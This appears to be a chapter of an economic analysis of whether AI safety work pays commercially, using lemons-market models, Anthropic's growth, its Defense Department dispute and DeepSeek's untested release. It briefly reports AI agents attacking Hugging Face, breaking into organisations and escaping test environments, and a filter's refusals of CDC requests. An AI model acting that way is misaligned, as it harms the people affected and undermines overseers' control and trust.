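Lawmakers have mostly left developers to check themselves, so a lot depends on whether safety is also good business. If customers pay more for a safe model, an executive who overrules the safety team loses money, and the team doesn't have to rely on that executive's goodwill. Anthropic has long claimed that safety attracts customers. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reported Dario Amodei's view that there are "synergies" between the company's safety work and models that appeal to businesses, because businesses value trust and reliability.

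### What buyers will pay for a claim they can't check

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them, so the average quality drops and the price falls further. Akerlof thought that guarantees, brand names and licences could help, because they give buyers a reason to believe a seller.

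The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that buyers would pay 100 for a safe model and 70 for an unsafe one, and that making a model safe costs the developer 15 per buyer. Safe models are worth making, since 100 − 15 = 85 is more than 70. But buyers can only pay according to what they believe. If they think a model is safe with probability *q*, they will pay 70 + 30*q*.

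A safe developer therefore earns 30 × (*q* for its own model − *q* for its rival's) more than an unsafe rival, before costs. It recovers the 15 it spent only if the belief *q* is at least 0.5 higher for its own model than for its rival's.

| Belief that the safe developer's model is safe | Belief that the unsafe rival's model is safe | Safe developer earns, after costs | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|
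| 0.5 | 0.5 | 70 | 85 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 79 | 85 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 85 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 82 | 79 |

In the first row, the careful developer loses its whole 15. Other developers would notice and cut their own safety spending. Once buyers learned that nobody was careful, the price would fall to 70.

A gap of 0.5, or 50 percentage points, is very large. In the earlier example of a skilled in-house team that is free to report, a clean report raised a reader's confidence that a model was safe from 80% to about 95%. Even perfect proof could raise it only to 100%, which would earn back 6 of the 15. Proof can cover its cost in this market only if buyers give an unchecked model at most a 50% chance of being safe, and even then the proof must be very strong. If they give it a 40% chance, the careful developer has to raise that to 90%, so its team would have to catch and report about 93% of serious problems.

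A company needs assurance of its safety team's work before that work can bring in sales, because buyers must already find the team credible. It can't count on those sales to establish the team's credibility.

Buyers also count only the harm they expect to suffer themselves. A bank cares whether a model leaks its customers' data, but if someone else uses the same model to make a weapon, most of the victims will be strangers to the bank. The gap between 100 and 70 may therefore leave out the dangers that safety frameworks mainly address.

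Research on technology races gives another reason to doubt that safety work pays commercially. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and being more careful slows it down. The chance of a disaster depends on how careful the winner was. More teams, or more hostility between them, can increase the danger. Better information about how capable each team is can also increase it, because a team that knows its rivals are close has more reason to skimp on safety.

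That model leaves out customers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) counts them, along with liability and regulation, among the forces that normally push companies to make safe products. These forces weaken when customers can't judge a product's safety or when the harm falls on other people. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think developers are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust each other, gain little by cheating, and would all suffer from an accident. The last condition seems to hold. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the industry's reputation and Anthropic's own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careful developer would then be harmed by some of its rivals' accidents,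 and its rivals would get some of the benefit of its care.

### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic's revenue is consistent with the claim that safety work pays commercially. It rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). More than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the year to September, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

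But other explanations fit the growth at least as well. Kahn himself concluded that Claude had been winning business customers largely because it did their work better, especially writing software. Until late 2025, Claude led almost all the public coding benchmarks. Amazon also invested heavily in Anthropic and offered Claude through its cloud service, the largest in the world, which let many companies start using Claude without finding a new supplier.

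The third quarter of 2026 was a rough test of the two explanations. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so if businesses were buying safety, Anthropic should have had an excellent quarter. Instead its growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thought the company had struggled relative to OpenAI and others, mainly because users disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned data retention problems with one model and claims that demand is seasonal.

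The test is rough because Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had broken into three organisations, so neither company looked especially safe. Large customers also can't change suppliers in a few weeks, and growth of 45% a quarter is still extremely fast, more than a fourfold increase over a year. Even so, a business that depended mainly on its reputation for safety would probably have gained something from its main rival's worst incident.

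### What business buyers weigh

Some buyers do care about safety. Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at Salesforce, told Kahn that the company's customers, particularly in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure. These industries have strict rules about customers' data, so an unsafe model would do them more harm. If a hospital valued a safe model over an unsafe one by 60 rather than 30, the gap in belief that a careful developer needed would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

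The other buyers in Kahn's article gave different reasons. Figma, a design software company, chose Claude for its code, and IBM liked how it handled old programming languages. Microsoft found it better with spreadsheets and presentations. Novo Nordisk, the drug company, used it to cut the time needed to produce clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks to 15 minutes or less. Only one of these five customers emphasised security, even though the article was about how safety was winning over big business. Five customers in a magazine article may not be representative of buyers in general.

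Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published a survey that gave Anthropic about a third of the business market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. OpenAI disputes the figures. Even if the figures are right, market shares don't show why anyone bought the product. A better study would offer buyers a series of choices between models with different prices, test scores and audit reports, and measure how much extra they would pay for the audit.

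Anthropic's sales staff define safety broadly. Kate Jensen, who runs its business in the Americas, told Kahn that customers trust Claude to do what they ask. That is a good reason to buy it, but a model that follows instructions perfectly can still help someone plan an attack. Buyers can judge reliability for themselves after a few weeks of use, so Akerlof's problem is much less serious there. But they could use a model for years without learning whether its developer had tested it properly for help with biological weapons.

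### The dispute with the Defense Department

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, made Anthropic choose between a safety commitment and a contract. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the department asked it to drop its usage limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

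Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He wrote to the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, a judgement the company based on its own training and testing. The limits were only contract terms, because Anthropic could not enforce them or see how the department used the model.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and gave it three days to agree. Amodei refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The same day OpenAI announced a deal that would in effect replace Claude with ChatGPT in classified work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The race models predict roughly this outcome, in which the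 customer gets what it wants from whichever developer objects least.

The next table lists what Anthropic lost in the dispute and what it may have gained. The losses come from its executives' court statements, which Reuters summarised in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The gains come from two reports by Fortune (2026).

| | Amount | Comment |
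|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts | More than $150 million a year | Includes contracts Anthropic only expected to win |
| Work for the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million | Expected revenue, lost when a partner switched to a rival model |
| Talks with financial firms | About $180 million | Disrupted, not necessarily lost |
| Two customers' contracts | $15 million and $5 million | One paused its contract, and the other cut its contract in half |
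| All 2026 revenue | "Multiple billions" at risk | Forecast by the chief financial officer |
| New users | More than a million a day in early March | Anthropic's own count |
| Free active users | Up more than 60% since January | Partly earlier than the dispute |

Anthropic was asking a court to lift the ban, so its executives had a reason to give high estimates of its losses. Some of the individual losses were small for a company this size. Losing $150 million a year in defence contracts, for example, would cost it about $38 million a quarter, or 0.3% of its second-quarter revenue. In April an appeals court refused to suspend one of the designations and called the financial risk to Anthropic "relatively contained", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The larger claim of billions in losses can't be checked, because nobody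 knows what Anthropic would have earned without the dispute.

The gains are just as uncertain. Claude became the most popular iPhone app, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ChatGPT's one-star reviews in Apple's App Store rose by 775%. But 9to5Mac reported that Claude had already entered the American store's top ten on 13 February, two weeks before the ban, after television adverts during the Super Bowl. Most new users probably paid nothing. If seven million people signed up in a week and 3% of them bought a $20 monthly subscription, which is a guess, they would bring in about $50 million a year, much less than the defence contracts.

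These users were also rewarding a public stand on military use, which anyone can understand from a headline. Very few of them are likely to have read a system card. Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the earlier pledge to pause, took effect the day Amodei met Hegseth. Judging by the sign-up figures, it seems to have put few people off.

In August the district court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation under a broader law. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority decided that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy on AI safety. The majority also accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain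 the department's operations. In mid-November Anthropic was still challenging that ruling, and contractors who used Claude in federal work still faced legal risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)).

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its dispute with the Defense Department over usage limits on Claude could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, and that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The dispute is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for a safety commitment, but poor evidence that doing so pays. The limits made Claude worth less to the Defense Department, and a developer with several customers like that would lose money on such limits even if everyone believed its claims.

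### Rivals that publish no tests

If buyers valued safety evidence, a developer that published none should lose business. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why in 1981. If sellers can prove their quality cheaply, the best ones will do so, and buyers will assume that those who stay silent are worse than average. The better of the silent sellers then have a reason to prove their quality too, and eventually only the worst stay silent.

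DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3.2 model in December 2025 with a system card that mentioned no safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the company might have run tests without publishing the results. Anyone could download the model, which DeepSeek said was nearly as capable as the best American ones. Users can easily remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, so testing before release matters more. The article said V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

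There is little sign that business users avoid downloadable models in general. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, these models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, according to Yeni Şafak. Many of them may have good published tests, so the shift doesn't measure how much buyers care about testing. But it happened while news about AI agents breaking out of their test environments was widespread, and the most obvious attraction of these models is their low price. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of customer spending on the platform, which suggests that customers pay extra for Claude on their harder tasks.

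Grossman and Milgrom's argument probably fails here because it assumes that buyers notice when a seller stays silent and care about what it might be hiding. A company that wants software to sort its invoices has little reason to wonder whether the model could help a terrorist. An unsafe rival can also lower the standard for others. If a model released the way V3.2 was reached a dangerous capability, OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases might let OpenAI weaken its own safeguards. Transformer also raised the concern that DeepSeek's silence would strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners.

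### Safety methods that improve the product

Some safety work pays for itself even if no one values safety for its own sake. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles, a method it calls constitutional AI, and Kahn credits the method with some of Claude's better performance on safety. Research into why models make things up, or why they obey instructions an attacker has hidden in a document, makes a model both safer and more useful at work, and customers see the results directly.

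Suppose in the example that these improvements earn back 12 of the 15 that safety costs. The careful developer then has to recover only 3 from its reputation, so the gap in belief it needs falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The skilled team that is free to report provides a gap of about 0.15, worth 4.6, so the developer makes a small profit. If the same team is under pressure, its clean report provides a gap of only 0.03, worth 1, and the developer makes a loss. Independence could pay for itself if buyers can tell a free team from one under pressure, but they usually can't.

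Other safety work only costs money. Filters that block dangerous requests also block some harmless ones. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic had to find a way to let the agency use the model properly. Testing whether a model could help with a biological weapon doesn't make it any better at writing software. In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful competitors.

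This difference could affect what a safety team works on. If a company supports its team because safety sells, the team's budget will tend to go to problems that customers notice. The team could end up having to justify its requests in terms of revenue, as the ethics staff did. It might have plenty of money for reliability research but struggle to get staff for tests that no customer asks about.

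### Selling safety and being safe

A developer's sales depend on what buyers believe, and testing is only one way to change that. Advertising, a public argument with the government or a letter to shareholders can also make a company look careful, and may cost less. In its prospectus, Anthropic presents its status as a public benefit corporation as consistent with its commitment to safety (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in the document and noted that Anthropic also tells investors it can't promise to achieve that purpose.

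Some critics go further and treat Anthropic's warnings as a sales technique. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused the company in 2025 of exaggerating threats to bring about rules it was well placed to follow. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* considers the charge that the safety reports are marketing, but its author says he cannot prove it. Anthropic's losses in the Defense Department dispute are evidence against the simplest version of the charge, because a company that only wanted to look safe could have accepted vaguer limits.

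Anthropic also hopes its example will lead rivals to match its standard. But Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that the spread of safety frameworks doesn't prove Anthropic caused it, because pressure from regulators could have led all the developers to write similar documents. Copying a framework is also easier than running the tests promised in it.

A company's reputation for safety might make its safety team less free to report bad news. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that mishandling safety risks could damage its brand, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Investors valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion in October, so a 1% drop after an alarming report would cost shareholders about $15 billion. Outside shareholders will find it hard to pressure management directly, because the founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary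 matters. But a tester who owns shares would still know that a bad result might lower their value.

Whether it pays to hide a bad result depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose publishing the result would cost a company 40 in lost sales, and hiding it would cost 100 if it came out later. Hiding it is then profitable if the chance of exposure is below 40%. A company that sells itself on safety would lose more either way. If publication cost it 60 and exposure cost it 200, because customers would feel deceived, hiding would pay only below 30%, so it would have less reason to hide the result than the first company. But if publication cost it 80 and exposure 160, hiding would pay up to 50%, and it would have more reason to. It isn't obvious which case is closer to the truth for any real developer.

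The chance of exposure is easier to change than customers' reactions. Outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers raise it, while broad redactions and limits on whom evaluators may talk to lower it. A company could also reduce the temptation to omit unfavorable results by deciding, before it runs the tests, which results its system card will include, and by keeping its sales staff out of the editing.
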